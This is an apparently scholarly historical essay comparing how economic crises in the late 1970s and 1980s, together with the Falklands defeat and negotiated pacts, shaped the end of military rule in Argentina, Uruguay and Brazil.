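For its first five years the government faced little open opposition, mainly because of the "dirty war", a campaign of secret abduction, torture and killing. The security forces kidnapped at least 7,840 people and perhaps as many as 30,000. The campaign broke up the left-wing guerrilla groups and made most other people afraid to organise. The government also kept business at a distance and made economic policy in secret.

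The first serious criticism of that policy came from inside the army. By 1980 senior generals were openly attacking it because of the bankruptcies, bank runs and capital flight, according to work by the political scientist David Pion-Berlin that Gillespie reviews in *From Authoritarian Crises to Democratic Transitions*. By Martínez de Hoz's last months in office, unions and business owners were protesting too. Some of these employers had presumably shut their businesses in 1976 to help bring the military to power.

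Viola took office in March 1981 and tried to talk to the civilian parties. In July five of them formed a joint front, the Multipartidaria, to press for a return to elections. Its two main members, the Peronists and the Radicals, had been bitter enemies until they agreed in 1970 to work together for democracy. The front would not give Viola the support he needed against the hardliners, and the army commander, General Leopoldo Galtieri, opposed elections and any revival of party activity. Galtieri removed Viola in December and made himself president.

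Galtieri appointed an orthodox economy minister, Roberto Alemann, while holding secret talks with Peronists about a pact with the unions and hoping to lead a political movement of his own. On 30 March 1982 the main union confederation marched in Buenos Aires. The police broke up the march violently and jailed the confederation's leader, Saúl Ubaldini. On 2 April Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas and which Britain had held since 1833. The landing was hugely popular. Ubaldini, just out of jail, offered to lead a union delegation to the islands for the new military governor's inauguration.

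### Whether the slump led to the war

Foreign reporters at *Newsweek* and *Time* concluded from the timing of the landing that it was an attempt to distract Argentines from their troubles, including unemployment of 13 per cent. (The Comisión por la Memoria puts unemployment in 1982 at 5.3 per cent, more than double the 1980 rate.) Many historians and political scientists have since treated the Falklands War as the textbook case of a diversionary war, one that a government starts to rally people who are turning against it.

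The march on 30 March cannot have caused the invasion, because the fleet had left port two days earlier, as Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001) point out in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*. The navy commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, had asked for an invasion plan in December 1981, and in early January the junta agreed to invade if talks with Britain in February failed. It first considered July, then May, but moved the date to 2 April because it expected Britain to send reinforcements after a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island.

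Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2021), in *¿Fue la crisis de las Malvinas una guerra de distracción?*, go further in disputing that the war was a diversion. They use sworn testimony that an official commission took from the commanders within a year of the war and the government declassified in 2012. They date the formal decision to 5 January, when Galtieri was new in office and, in their view, still popular. The junta had prepared no propaganda campaign, and Alemann could not have planned for the landing's economic effects because he learned of it only that morning. They also note that the same military government came within hours of war with Chile in December 1978, when public support for the officers was high and Argentina had won the football World Cup a few months earlier.

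This evidence has some weaknesses. The lack of a propaganda campaign could be explained equally well by secrecy or by indifference to public opinion. Schenoni and colleagues place the 1978 episode at the start of an economic upswing, but output fell by 3.9 per cent that year, and real wages were little more than half their 1975 level. The witnesses were explaining a lost war to a commission that was deciding who was to blame, and few officers would have admitted sending conscripts to die for the government's popularity. Even the January decision is in some doubt. Schenoni and colleagues cite Rear-Admiral Gualter Allara, who commanded the fleet, among those who confirmed that the junta had decided by then, yet *The Year of the Malvinas* quotes him as saying, "It was only a contingency plan."

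The slump could also have led to war more slowly, by dividing the officers. Andrés Fontana, whose work Gillespie reviews, argues that Galtieri, like Viola before him, needed a quick success, and that war might unite an officer corps bitterly divided over economic policy. Recent historians whom Schenoni and colleagues cite believe that Galtieri accepted the invasion plan in return for the navy's support for his presidency. Schenoni and colleagues explain the war by Argentina's long decline, arguing that leaders who feel they have lost something take bigger risks to recover it. But Argentina had the same grievance in 1978, when Admiral Massera proposed a similar invasion and the other two commanders voted it down. By December 1981, the economy had helped to discredit President Viola, and Galtieri, the army commander, wanted to replace him, so the navy could set conditions for its support.

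The claim that the slump prompted the war seems most defensible in this indirect form. It holds only if Viola fell largely because of the economy, which is likely but hard to prove, since his contacts with the political parties also alarmed the hardliners.

### Whether the slump or the defeat ended the regime

Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June 1982, and Galtieri lost the presidency within days. The army chose a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, to succeed him, and the navy and air force left the junta rather than share responsibility for the choice. Bignone took office on 1 July with the task of arranging elections.

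Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that the military would probably have stayed in power if Argentina had not lost the war, and they cite several historians who agree. They say the dirty war had broken up unions, parties and protest groups so thoroughly that the officers "could afford to govern without being liked." Events in March 1982 partly support this. The unions' boldest protest in six years gained nothing, and its leader was jailed. Argentina had reached the challenge stage, one of Krishnarajan's four steps from crisis to breakdown, but the government had defeated the challenge.

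The other view, taken in the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's brutal dictatorship dug its own grave with Malvinas ‘military adventure’* (2022), is that the regime was already close to collapse before the landing in April 1982. Evidence for this includes the generals' criticism of economic policy in 1980, the business protests, the formation of the Multipartidaria and the removal of a president after nine months. Output fell by 6.2 per cent in 1981. The political scientist William Smith credits popular movements with defeating the regime, but Gillespie asks why they had not done so earlier if they could do it by 1983.

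By early 1982 the regime was moving away from elections. The slump had helped to bring down Viola, who had at least been willing to talk to the parties, and he was replaced by a hardliner who hoped to stay in power. Bolivia's officers had likewise seized power during a currency crisis in 1980. Economic failure turned Argentina's officers against one another and made the government unstable, but it had not yet led them to give up power.

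Argentina's previous military government suggests what might have happened without a war. It fractured after violent protests in 1969 and went through three presidents, the second of whom, like Viola, lasted nine months. It handed over to civilians in 1973 without losing a war. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen reject the comparison because repression was far milder then and protest far stronger. They have a point, but fear can fade, and output fell by another 5.2 per cent in 1982. A government that could not agree on a president or an economic policy would also have faced the halt in bank lending that August. It seems likely that the officers would have left within a few years anyway, though probably later and with more control over the terms. Fontana may well be right that a victory would have reunited the armed forces and postponed their departure for a long time.

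The defeat therefore explains the timing of the military's withdrawal better than the slump does. Losing the war forced the officers out when six years of economic failure had not, because it discredited them as soldiers. They could blame an economy minister for the banking crisis and dismiss him, but the three commanders had planned the war themselves.

### Leaving without a guarantee

The officers feared trials for the dirty war most, and they had some time to bargain. Scott Mainwaring and the political scientist Eduardo Viola, in work that Gillespie cites, find that the military kept a fair amount of control for the rest of 1982 because the public was passive and confused after the defeat. That changed with a tax revolt in Buenos Aires and the first successful general strike since the coup. In November the high command gave the parties a list of terms, including no inquiry into the repression,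 and the parties refused.

The parties refused partly because the officers could threaten only another coup, and a divided army that had just lost a war was in no state to carry one out. Fontana adds that the parties handled the situation well by avoiding mass mobilisation, which might have given the hardliners an excuse for a crackdown, and by signing no pact. With an election coming, they only needed to wait.

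The economy gave the parties another reason to keep their distance from Bignone, since any party that made a pact with him risked sharing the blame for it. In July and August 1982 his ministers had rescued indebted firms by holding interest rates far below inflation, which shrank the real value of both the firms' debts and savers' deposits. The relief was brief because the next economic team returned to tight money. The government then raised public employees' pay and increasingly printed money to cover it, the exchange-rate guarantees and payments on the foreign debt. Prices rose more than fivefold in 1983.

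In September 1983, five weeks before the election, the government decreed an amnesty for itself. The Peronist candidate, Ítalo Luder, considered its effects legally irreversible. As acting president in October 1975, Luder had extended the army's campaign against the guerrillas to the whole country. The Radical candidate, Raúl Alfonsín, promised to annul the amnesty and accused Peronist union leaders of a secret deal with the military. Alfonsín won on 30 October with about 52 per cent of the vote. The Peronists had never before lost a free presidential election. He took office on 10 December, and Congress annulled the amnesty before the end of the month. Two years later a civilian court sentenced Videla and Massera to life in prison and Viola to seventeen years.

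## Uruguay: the currency crash and the negotiated exit

Uruguay's officers gave up power in March 1985, fifteen months after Argentina's, and got better terms than the Argentines, who had left without any guarantee against prosecution. The Uruguayan withdrawal had begun much earlier, in November 1980, when voters rejected a constitution that would have made the military's political role permanent. By early 1982 the government had set dates for elections and a handover. The currency collapsed only in November 1982. Because the political defeat came before the crash, Uruguay shows more clearly than Bolivia or Argentina how a slump affects a military withdrawal.

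### The vote of November 1980

Uruguay's armed forces took power in stages in 1972 and 1973, after crushing the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement. They kept the elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, in office. The Colorados and the Nationals, better known as the Blancos, had dominated politics since the nineteenth century, and both drew votes from every class. A left-wing coalition, the Broad Front, had won 18 per cent of the vote in 1971. The officers outlawed much of the left and suspended the two old parties. But they removed Bordaberry in 1976 after he proposed abolishing parties altogether. The officers said they did not want the historic responsibility for doing that.

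The military's draft constitution would have restored elections, parties and independent courts, but according to *No Higher Law* (2024), a council of military leaders could have overruled all of them. The left would have remained illegal, and the two old parties would have had to agree on a single candidate for the first presidential term. Rial (1990), in *Los partidos politicos uruguayos en el proceso de transicion hacia la democracia*, reports that when some of the government's civilian allies doubted voters would accept this, a general answered that they were there to make a constitution, not to look for results.

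On 30 November 1980, 57 per cent voted No on a turnout of 87 per cent. Most observers had expected a Yes, whether through fear, official propaganda or fraud. But the officers had left the old electoral court and its safeguards in place, and they admitted defeat at once.

The economy was doing well by Uruguayan standards. Hanson and de Melo (2018), in *The Uruguayan Experience with Liberalization and Stabilization, 1974-1981*, put growth at 3.8 per cent a year in that period, compared with 0.7 per cent between 1956 and 1974. Workers had seen little of this growth. Gonzalez, in *Uruguay, 1980-1981*, first presented in March 1982, describes a severe cut in real wages under the military and notes that the officers themselves had been worried about pay since 1980. The No vote came before the slump, but some No voters may well have been thinking of their wages.

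Gonzalez tested three explanations of the 1980 No vote against the returns from Uruguay's nineteen departments. One was that the left's natural supporters had multiplied under military rule, even though its organisations had been destroyed. In 1971, three measures together accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the left's vote between departments, adjusted for the number of measures: how urban a department was, how many industrial workers it had, and how many people had middle- and upper-level urban jobs. The same measures accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in the 1980 No vote.

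The other two explanations were that voters had followed their party leaders and that the centre and left had combined against the right. Both predict much the same pattern, because most leaders had taken sides along those lines. Neither did much better, at 21 to 24 per cent. Gonzalez concluded that the No majority included voters from every political group, but that only the left voted solidly against the draft.

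Uruguay has only nineteen departments, and Montevideo counts as just one, though its metropolitan area holds about half the population. Rial thinks party loyalties mattered more than Gonzalez allows, since the parties' results in 1971, 1982 and 1984 were fairly consistent. In his account, the leaders secured their regular supporters and floating voters decided the outcome, many of them glad of a safe and secret way to show their dislike of the government. Neither author treats the economy as a main cause, and neither did the US State Department at the time. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Christopher to President Carter*, Christopher attributed the result to the military's unpopularity and public concern about its plans to keep a decisive role.

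To explain why the officers accepted the result, Gonzalez points to the way they governed. A group of formally equal generals made the decisions, and they disagreed about the country's political future, so the electorate could arbitrate between them. The officers also shared much of Uruguay's civilian political culture and had less prestige than their counterparts in neighbouring countries, with no conscript army or famous victories. They replaced their failed plan with a new timetable: party primaries in 1982, a national election in 1984 and civilian government by March 1985.

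### The peso collapses

The government had adopted its own tablita in 1978. Oddone and Marandino show in *The History of Uruguay* that inflation fell from 83 per cent in December 1979 to 11 per cent in November 1982, while the peso appreciated in real terms. The harm from this appreciation was masked for a time because Argentina's peso was overvalued too. Uruguayan goods and property did not look expensive to Argentines, and their spending helped to feed a boom. Free movement of capital and bank secrecy had also turned Montevideo into a regional financial centre, so its banks depended on the confidence of foreign depositors, many of them Argentine.

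Argentina's devaluations of 1981 took away much of that demand. Uruguay's growth slowed to 1.9 per cent that year, and output fell by 9.4 per cent in 1982. The current-account deficit, the gap between what the country spent abroad and what it earned there, widened from about 5 per cent of output to 10.7 per cent just as foreign loans became harder to get. The central bank covered the difference from its reserves while also lending to the government.

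In November 1982 the government abandoned its exchange-rate timetable. The price of a dollar rose by 149 per cent, so dollar debts cost about two and a half times as much in pesos. The damage was unusually widespread because private borrowers owed 53 per cent of the country's foreign-currency debt at the end of 1981, an unprecedented share for Uruguay. Official policy had encouraged ranchers and manufacturers to borrow in dollars, and according to Country Studies, the peso's collapse bankrupted thousands of people and businesses.

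The central bank bought the bad loans of four failed banks and took others from Citibank and Bank of America in exchange for government debt in dollars. Public debt rose from 20 per cent of output in 1981 to 122 per cent in 1985. These rescues explain part of the increase, and the rest came from borrowing to rebuild the reserves and from the devaluation's effect on existing dollar debts.

Inflation climbed to 51.5 per cent in 1983, further eroding already low wages, and unemployment reached 17 per cent. Country Studies' *Restructuring under the Military Regime, 1973-85* puts the fall in output from 1982 to 1984 at one sixth. That made Uruguay's slump much deeper than Argentina's.

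### Primaries, a rally and a strike

The peso collapsed two days before the party primaries. A law agreed in June of that year had allowed the Colorados, the Blancos and the Civic Union, a small Catholic party, to reorganise, but not the left. The Blancos won 49.1 per cent of the vote and the Colorados 41.8. Within the Blancos, 81 per cent of the vote went to supporters of Wilson Ferreira, an exiled leader whom the military wanted to arrest for alleged links with subversion. Among the Colorados, the faction that had backed the military took only 31 per cent. Together, these shares mean that the military's opponents in the two old parties won more than two thirds of all votes cast, although voting was voluntary and turnout was only about 60 per cent.

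Rial sees no sign that the crash affected the result. The vote came only two days later, hardly enough time for anyone to go bankrupt, so this is weak evidence that the economy did not matter. But voters had already lived through most of a year of recession. The 1980 vote is a more telling comparison, because a clear majority voted against the military while the economy was still growing.

Mass protest came after the crash. Unions formed a new national organisation around a May Day rally in 1983. In July, talks between the officers and the parties broke down because the military still wanted new security powers in the constitution. On 27 November, a year after the devaluation, the whole opposition held a rally at which a single proclamation was read on everyone's behalf. A general strike followed in January 1984.

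Lost jobs and shrinking wages during the slump surely helped to fill the streets, but Rial found that frequent dismissals also made workers harder to organise. The protests grew after the talks had failed, and the opposition parties encouraged them as a way to restart negotiations. With the Broad Front banned, most of its voters had gone to Ferreira. Some officers tolerated the protests because they wanted the left back in politics to take those votes away from him. The Colorados had made the same calculation.

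### What was agreed at the Naval Club

In March 1984 the military freed the Broad Front's leader, Líber Seregni, a retired general whom it had held for most of the previous decade. Ferreira came home in mid-1984, hoping that a popular uprising would protect him, but there was none and the military imprisoned him. In July the government legalised enough of the left for the Broad Front to compete in elections, but it did not legalise the Communist Party under its own name.

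The commanders of the three services and delegates from the Colorados, the Broad Front and the Civic Union held the final talks at the Naval Club in Montevideo and reached agreement on 3 August. Wikiwand's *Naval Club Pact* lists Julio María Sanguinetti among the Colorado delegates, and a socialist and a Christian Democrat for the Broad Front. The Blancos, probably the largest opposition party at the time judging by the 1982 vote, refused to attend while the military still banned politicians and parties and kept their leader in detention.

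The agreement confirmed the November election and restored the constitution of 1967. The officers obtained several temporary additions:

- The National Security Council would survive, but only to give advice.
- The government could declare a "state of insurrection" and use military courts.
- The armed forces would keep control over who became a senior commander.
- The new Parliament would consider whether to make these changes permanent, and voters would have the last word.

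The military issued the terms as its own decree, without any party's signature, which let it present the return of civilian rule as something it had granted. Of the decree's additions, only the rule on senior appointments was ever used, and Parliament soon weakened it. The president never called the council, Parliament never took up the constitutional changes, and the decree lapsed after a year.

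The officers gained more from the election itself. Ferreira stayed in prison until it was over, and Seregni, though free, could not stand. The Broad Front, back on the ballot, took 21.3 per cent, and the Blancos fell to 35 per cent. The Colorados won with 41.2 per cent, slightly less than their share in 1982. Sanguinetti, the civilian the officers trusted most, became president on 1 March 1985.

The published terms did not deal with torture, killings or disappearances. The publisher's description of Gillespie's *Negotiating Democracy*, as listed on Adlibris, refers to an "implicit commitment" by the politicians not to prosecute. An unwritten promise could not bind judges or the Blancos, who had not taken part in the talks. Victims soon brought cases, and in 1986 the military command announced that officers would not appear in court. Parliament gave way that December and passed an amnesty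 with the support of Ferreira's faction. Rial argues that the faction backed it because Ferreira had concluded that neither he nor his party could win the next election against a military veto. Opponents of the law forced a referendum in April 1989. Voters upheld the amnesty, by 55 per cent according to Rial, though a majority in Montevideo voted against it.

### What the crash added

The crash did not bring the handover forward. The election and the transfer of power took place in the months the government had chosen before the peso fell. In a 1985 paper that Gillespie reviews, Gonzalez nevertheless says that the economic crisis accelerated the transition from 1982 by reducing support for the regime among the public and the elite. Both accounts can be true if the slump kept the officers from postponing the handover. Military governments often break promises to leave power on schedule, and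 the failed talks of July 1983 would have given this one an excuse to delay. Gillespie (1991), in *Party and military strategies in the “dialogue”*, finds that economic performance was becoming a serious worry for the officers and for business, and that top generals were starting to see power as a liability, though in public they sounded as unyielding as ever.

Rial gives the economy almost no weight, partly because he sets out to explain the transition through the choices of parties and officers and treats politics as largely independent of economic conditions. On his own evidence, the army's "professionals", led by General Hugo Medina, wanted the army to stop governing before the role damaged it further. A bankrupt economy must have made that argument easier to win against President Gregorio Álvarez, who hoped to keep a political role.

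Business turned against the regime less than its losses would suggest. The ranchers became open critics, but Gonzalez was already reporting complaints from every part of business, even the bankers, before the crash. Manufacturers suffered badly from their debts but, as Gillespie notes, did not mobilise politically. The financial sector stayed loyal for so long that the opposition left the bankers' association out of its 1984 talks with business and the unions. Few owners had much to fear from civilian rule, since neither of the old parties threatened private property.

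The officers' bargaining position weakened. In 1980 they wanted a permanent power to overrule elected governments, but in 1984 they settled for an advisory council. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the slump, because voters had rejected the larger demand while the economy was growing, and the parties had refused a version of it in 1983.

Uruguay's officers kept what they did because they had something to trade. The Broad Front needed legal recognition, and the Colorados stood to gain from a divided opposition vote. The officers understood this. A military staff paper on the 1984 talks, published by the archive Sitios de Memoria (2022), lists the parties' weak points. It predicts that politicians who had denounced the armed forces would have trouble justifying concessions, and it describes the Broad Front as the most fragile party because its member groups disagreed. Because the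 army was still united, it could exploit such differences and credibly threaten to call off the election. Argentina's officers could do neither because they were divided and had lost a war, even though Argentina's economy had shrunk less than Uruguay's.

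## Brazil: a slow opening and the debt crisis

Brazil's officers handed the presidency to a civilian on 15 March 1985, two weeks after Uruguay's. They had ruled since 1964 and had been preparing some kind of exit since 1974, when General Ernesto Geisel, the fourth of five military presidents, began what Brazilians call the *abertura*, or opening. The opening began after six years of very fast growth. The recession did not start until 1981, so it cannot have caused the opening, though it may have changed how the process ended.

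### Elections under military rule

The officers who seized power in 1964 disagreed about how long to keep it. According to Alston, Melo and colleagues (2016), in *From Disorder to Growth and Back*, the moderates around the first president, General Humberto Castelo Branco, wanted an early return to democracy, so they left the constitution, Congress and the electoral calendar in place. The hard-liners cared more about internal order and the threat of communism. They prevailed in October 1965, when the government's candidates for governor lost in five states. Castelo Branco then abolished the existing parties and allowed two new ones, ARENA for the government's supporters and the MDB for the opposition. Voters also lost the right to choose the president and the governors. Congress survived, but a bill the president declared urgent became law if legislators did not vote on it in time.

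In December 1968 Congress refused to let the government prosecute a congressman. The government responded with the Fifth Institutional Act, which suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court, for national security offences. It kept Congress closed for most of 1969, and the security forces tortured prisoners on a large scale while hunting down a few armed left-wing groups.

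Even then the officers did not abolish elections or the legal opposition. The Brazilian political scientist Bolívar Lamounier, whose work Gillespie reviews, considers this the main difference between Brazil and its southern neighbours. He argues that the officers had no other source of legitimacy to replace elections, and that they shared a wider Brazilian dislike of one-man rule. Geisel could therefore begin his opening by letting the 1974 congressional elections run fairly freely.

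### Why Geisel began the opening

Historians have not settled why the opening began. Many treat it as the personal project of Geisel and his chief adviser, General Golbery do Couto e Silva. But Pereira (2021) shows in *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian 'Decompression' and Democracy* that senior officials were already discussing it under Geisel's predecessor, Emílio Médici, whose government was the most repressive of the military regime. In October 1972 Médici's chief of staff, Leitão de Abreu, asked the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington how an authoritarian government could relax its rule. Leitão de Abreu had a personal interest in the answer because he hoped to become president as a civilian.

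Huntington recommended a dominant party like Mexico's, closely tied to organised economic interests. Lemos (2014), in *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression*, thinks that Geisel and his successor followed this advice closely. Pereira finds that they took only the parts they would have thought of anyway, such as moving gradually. Pereira seems to be right, because Brazil never built a party of that kind.

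The most common explanation for the opening is conflict within the military. Stepan argues in *Rethinking Military Politics* that the intelligence services, which the officers had built up to strengthen their hold on power, became a threat to the military leaders, who then looked for civilian allies against them. The Arab Reform Initiative adds that Geisel feared the struggle between hard-liners and soft-liners would destroy the integrity of the armed forces. According to International IDEA's *Democratic Transitions*, the soft-liners saw military rule as temporary and expected the military to lose civilian support if nobody restrained the hard-liners.

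Geisel's conduct fits this explanation. In January 1976 he dismissed the army commander in São Paulo after a second prisoner in three months died in military custody there. In 1977 he dismissed his army minister, a hard-liner who wanted to succeed him. A legal opposition and a less censored press were useful to him because they could expose what his subordinates were hiding from him.

Lamounier suggests another motive for the opening. So few technocrats were making decisions that the government had lost touch with the people its policies affected, and the policies suffered. *Geisel, Figueiredo, and the liberalization of the authoritarian regime in Brazil (1974-1985)* (2005) emphasises the leaders' ambition to win legitimacy through elections and then hand over to reliable civilians from the government party, under a restricted democracy that protected the military's interests. The leaders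 made this plan while the economy was doing well. Lemos likewise describes the regime as at its economic and political height in mid-1973, when Geisel's selection as the next president became public.

The opening was therefore never meant to let the opposition win. Bresser Pereira (1984), in *A dialética da redemocratização e da abertura*, distinguishes it from the redemocratisation that Brazilian society was demanding, and describes it as a way for the government to keep control by conceding some changes and postponing the rest. ARENA kept its majority in 1974, but the popular vote was close. In 1978 the MDB clearly won the popular vote, and the government kept its majority only by manipulating how votes were converted into seats. Geisel then replaced the Fifth Institutional Act with milder emergency powers. His successor, General João Figueiredo, let exiles return and ended the two-party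 system. ARENA became the PDS, and most of the MDB became the PMDB. The opposition now also included the Workers' Party, which grew out of the metalworkers' strikes of 1978 to 1980 around São Paulo.

### Growth on borrowed money

Brazil's output grew by an average of 8.9 per cent a year from 1968 to 1980, according to Pitts in *Until the Storm Passes*. Growth was fastest between 1968 and 1973, the years of the "economic miracle". In *The Brazilian Borrowing Experience*, Frieden attributes this growth to three policies. The government held down wages, cutting the real minimum wage in Rio de Janeiro by 34 per cent between 1964 and 1967. It rebuilt the financial system, using indexation to protect savers and lenders from inflation. It also made borrowing from foreign banks easy.

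When the price of oil jumped in late 1973, Brazil's current-account deficit rose from $1.7 billion to $7.1 billion in a year. The government chose to borrow to pay for oil and finance new industries, instead of closing the gap by cutting imports and accepting slower growth, as Macmillan's *Development and Dictatorship in Brazil* recounts.

State companies did much of the borrowing. By 1981 they owed $32.2 billion abroad, nearly half the country's debt, for projects such as steel mills, telephone networks and the Itaipu dam. They bought much of their equipment from private Brazilian manufacturers and placed between two thirds and three quarters of domestic orders for capital goods (machinery and other equipment used in production). Those manufacturers borrowed too, many of them through subsidised credit from the national development bank. Others used a scheme called Resolution 63, under which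 Brazilian banks borrowed dollars abroad and lent the equivalent in cruzeiros, the local currency, usually for six months. The firm, not the bank, bore the loss if the cruzeiro fell during that time.

Frieden's figures show how the debt grew. The last column is calculated from them. He warns that the statistics are rough and probably understate short-term debt, especially from 1978 to 1981.

| Year | Output ($ billion) | Current-account balance ($ billion) | Foreign debt ($ billion) | Debt (% of output) |
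|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 79.3 | −1.7 | 13.8 | 17 |
| 1974 | 101.7 | −7.1 | 18.5 | 18 |
| 1975 | 116.8 | −6.7 | 22.2 | 19 |
| 1976 | 133.5 | −6.0 | 28.7 | 21 |
| 1977 | 148.8 | −4.0 | 34.9 | 23 |
| 1978 | 167.5 | −7.0 | 47.8 | 29 |
| 1979 | 199.8 | −10.7 | 53.9 | 27 |
| 1980 | 244.1 | −12.9 | 60.8 | 25 |
| 1981 | 261.7 | −11.7 | 70.0 | 27 |
| 1982 | 277.3 | −16.3 | 83.3 | 30 |
| 1983 | 208.7 | −6.8 | 91.6 | 44 |
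| 1984 | 219.0 | +0.5 | 99.8 | 46 |
| 1985 | 230.0 | −1.6 | 99.7 | 43 |

Brazil's ratio of debt to output hardly rose between 1978 and 1982, because output measured in dollars grew almost as fast as the debt. The ratio jumped in 1983, mostly because devaluation cut the dollar value of output by a quarter. The earlier strain came from net interest payments, which rose from $2.7 billion in 1978 to $9.2 billion in 1981, while export prices fell by 30 per cent relative to import prices between 1979 and 1981. Interest and repayments together took 72 per cent of export earnings in 1981.

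### The recession of 1981 to 1983

Antônio Delfim Netto, who took charge of economic policy in August 1979, at first hoped to avoid austerity. But inflation accelerated, the reserves shrank, and foreign banks became reluctant to lend. He devalued the cruzeiro by 30 per cent that December, then turned to austerity. To keep loans coming in, the government cut public investment and let domestic interest rates rise high enough that firms would prefer to borrow abroad. Consumer credit soon cost more than 50 per cent a year after inflation, and bank loans to industry cost almost as much.

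By Frieden's figures, Brazil's manufacturing output fell by 10 per cent in 1981, when banks were still lending and the government was deliberately slowing the economy to protect its credit. UMass Amherst's *Military Dictatorship and Conservative Modernization, 1964-1985* calls the recession an immediate consequence of the debt crisis, which is true only if the crisis includes the squeeze that preceded Mexico's announcement in August 1982. Manufacturing output stagnated in 1982 and fell by another 8 per cent in 1983. Capital goods output fell by 19, 11 and 20 per cent in those three years, to less than three fifths of its 1980 level. Total output fell by at least 8 per cent between 1980 and 1983, and output per person by more than 15 per cent.

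After Mexico's announcement the banks refused to lend Brazil new money. The government turned to the IMF after the elections of November 1982 and spent the next two years in a series of agreements and debt renegotiations. In February 1983 it devalued the currency by another 30 per cent. Inflation rose from 55.8 per cent in 1979 to 223 per cent in 1984, and real wages fell steeply.

### Which businesses turned against the government

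Brazilian industrialists had begun to complain well before the recession, and in the 1970s some campaigned against the spread of state companies. Mainwaring and Viola, whose work Gillespie reviews, think this campaign mattered in the early years of the opening. Amaral (2022) attributes the discontent after 1974 to the growing number of state companies, which restricted private initiative, and to an increasingly powerful executive, which shut business owners out of the main economic decisions.

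The second complaint is easier to understand than the first, because many of these manufacturers depended on orders from state companies. Frieden reports that between 1972 and 1984 the state companies' share of sales by the 200 largest firms rose from 35 to 56 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from foreign-owned firms, whose share fell from 42 to 23 per cent. The share of Brazilian private firms fell only from 23 to 21 per cent.

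In late 1978 a group of prominent businessmen publicly called for democracy, arguing that only a democratic system could absorb social tensions without turning them into class conflict. Manufacturing was growing at about 7 per cent a year, so the slump cannot have prompted the appeal. But most other businessmen were still content with the government. In a survey in early 1980, 41 per cent of businessmen rated it good or excellent and 10 per cent bad or awful. By July 1983, 13 per cent approved and 43 per cent disapproved. Delfim Netto's approval fell even further, from 69 to 12 per cent.

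Frieden explains this change by what each sector stood to lose. Domestic industrialists, especially the makers of capital goods around São Paulo, had depended on state orders and cheap credit, and the government cut both at once. Its interest-rate policy had also pushed firms to borrow in dollars. Brazilian banks' outstanding borrowing under Resolution 63 rose from $7.7 billion at the end of 1979 to $16.1 billion at the end of 1982, just before the second large devaluation. Antônio Ermírio de Moraes, who ran the largest private Brazilian company, called that devaluation a betrayal of firms that the government had induced to borrow abroad.

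Bankers had little reason to object, since they lent at very high rates while their customers carried the exchange risk. Most of them supported the government until the crisis became desperate. Export farmers also stayed loyal because they received subsidised credit and needed good relations with foreign markets. The quarrel divided business, and one machinery maker blamed the banks for profiting from the policy that was ruining industry.

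In July 1983 the businessmen who had issued the 1978 appeal led a call to radically renegotiate the foreign debt and end austerity. Others wanted a change in who governed. The head of one group of companies said, "No ruler can bankrupt a country in four years, but in seventeen, it's possible."

Many industrialists had supported the coup in 1964, when a weak economy and labour unrest seemed to threaten their property. Twenty years later, owners and workers in the same factories both wanted lower interest rates and new orders, and the main opposition party promised to reduce the rates. Frieden concludes that this alliance left the military unable to keep power. His evidence that business opinion changed is strong, but it is harder to show that business opinion decided the outcome. The government gave firms some relief by moving part of their debts to the public sector. Between 1980 and 1983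 the debts of a large sample of private Brazilian firms fell from 93 to 68 per cent of their owners' capital. The outcome also depended on politicians deserting the government, which they did partly because of personal rivalry.

### Governors, crowds and the electoral college

The government prepared for the November 1982 elections by changing the rules. It required voters to choose the same party for every office, expecting loyalty to local PDS politicians to help the party's candidates for governor. It also changed the make-up of the electoral college that would choose the next president, and restored the two-thirds majority requirement for constitutional amendments.

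These changes only partly worked. In São Paulo, voters who wanted an opposition governor now had to vote for opposition mayors as well, and the number of towns under the PMDB rose from 41 to more than 300. Opposition parties won ten governorships, including those of the three largest industrial states, and together took a narrow majority in the Chamber of Deputies. The PDS kept control of the Senate and led by thirty votes in the 686-member electoral college, a lead that sixteen defectors would be enough to overturn.

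Early in 1983 a new PMDB deputy, Dante de Oliveira, proposed a constitutional amendment to let voters choose Figueiredo's successor directly. The campaign for it, called Diretas Já ("direct elections now"), started slowly, with only about 15,000 people at a rally in São Paulo in November. It grew after opposition governors backed it, paying for publicity and making public transport free. At least 300,000 people gathered in São Paulo on 25 January 1984, about a million in Rio de Janeiro on 10 April, and around 1.4 million in São Paulo six days later. In one poll 83 per cent of Brazilians supported direct elections, including three quarters of those who identified with the PDS.

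Figueiredo offered direct elections in 1988 instead. He also declared a state of emergency in Brasília, restricted television coverage, and urged PDS deputies who were unwilling to vote no to stay away. An absence had the same effect as a no vote, because the amendment needed two thirds of all 479 deputies, present or not. The opposition therefore needed 76 PDS votes. On 25 April most PDS deputies did not appear, and the amendment failed. Pitts takes their absence as a sign of how weak the government had become, since even its allies did not want to be seen defending it.

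The PDS still had to choose a candidate, and Figueiredo, worn out and in poor health, had declined to pick one. Paulo Maluf, a wealthy former governor of São Paulo, began courting the party's delegates one by one. Figueiredo detested him and thought him corrupt. In June 1984 the party's president, José Sarney, proposed a primary that would probably have favoured Maluf's rival, Vice President Aureliano Chaves. Maluf's supporters blocked it, and Sarney resigned immediately. In July Sarney and Chaves led a group of PDS dissidents, the Liberal Front, into an alliance with the PMDB. The alliance's candidate for president was Tancredo Neves, the governor of Minas Gerais, with Sarney as his running mate.

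The generals found Neves acceptable. In January 1983, Figueiredo's army minister had privately said that the military might support him as a compromise candidate. Neves distrusted mass politics, praised Figueiredo in public and offered to help the PDS contender Mário Andreazza, a colonel, if Figueiredo backed him. He kept endorsing direct elections while preparing to win an indirect one. On 15 January 1985 the electoral college chose Neves over Maluf. Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died without taking office, so the presidency went to Sarney, who had led the military's party until seven months before the vote.

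### What the slump changed

The slump played no part in the decision to open the political system, which the officers had been considering since 1972. It also didn't obviously bring civilian rule forward, since Sarney took over when Figueiredo's term ran out and Figueiredo had wanted a civilian successor. Frieden writes that liberalisation would have been slower and less thorough without the crisis. There is better evidence that the crisis made liberalisation more thorough than that it made it faster, although a stronger government might have found a reason to put another officer in the presidency.

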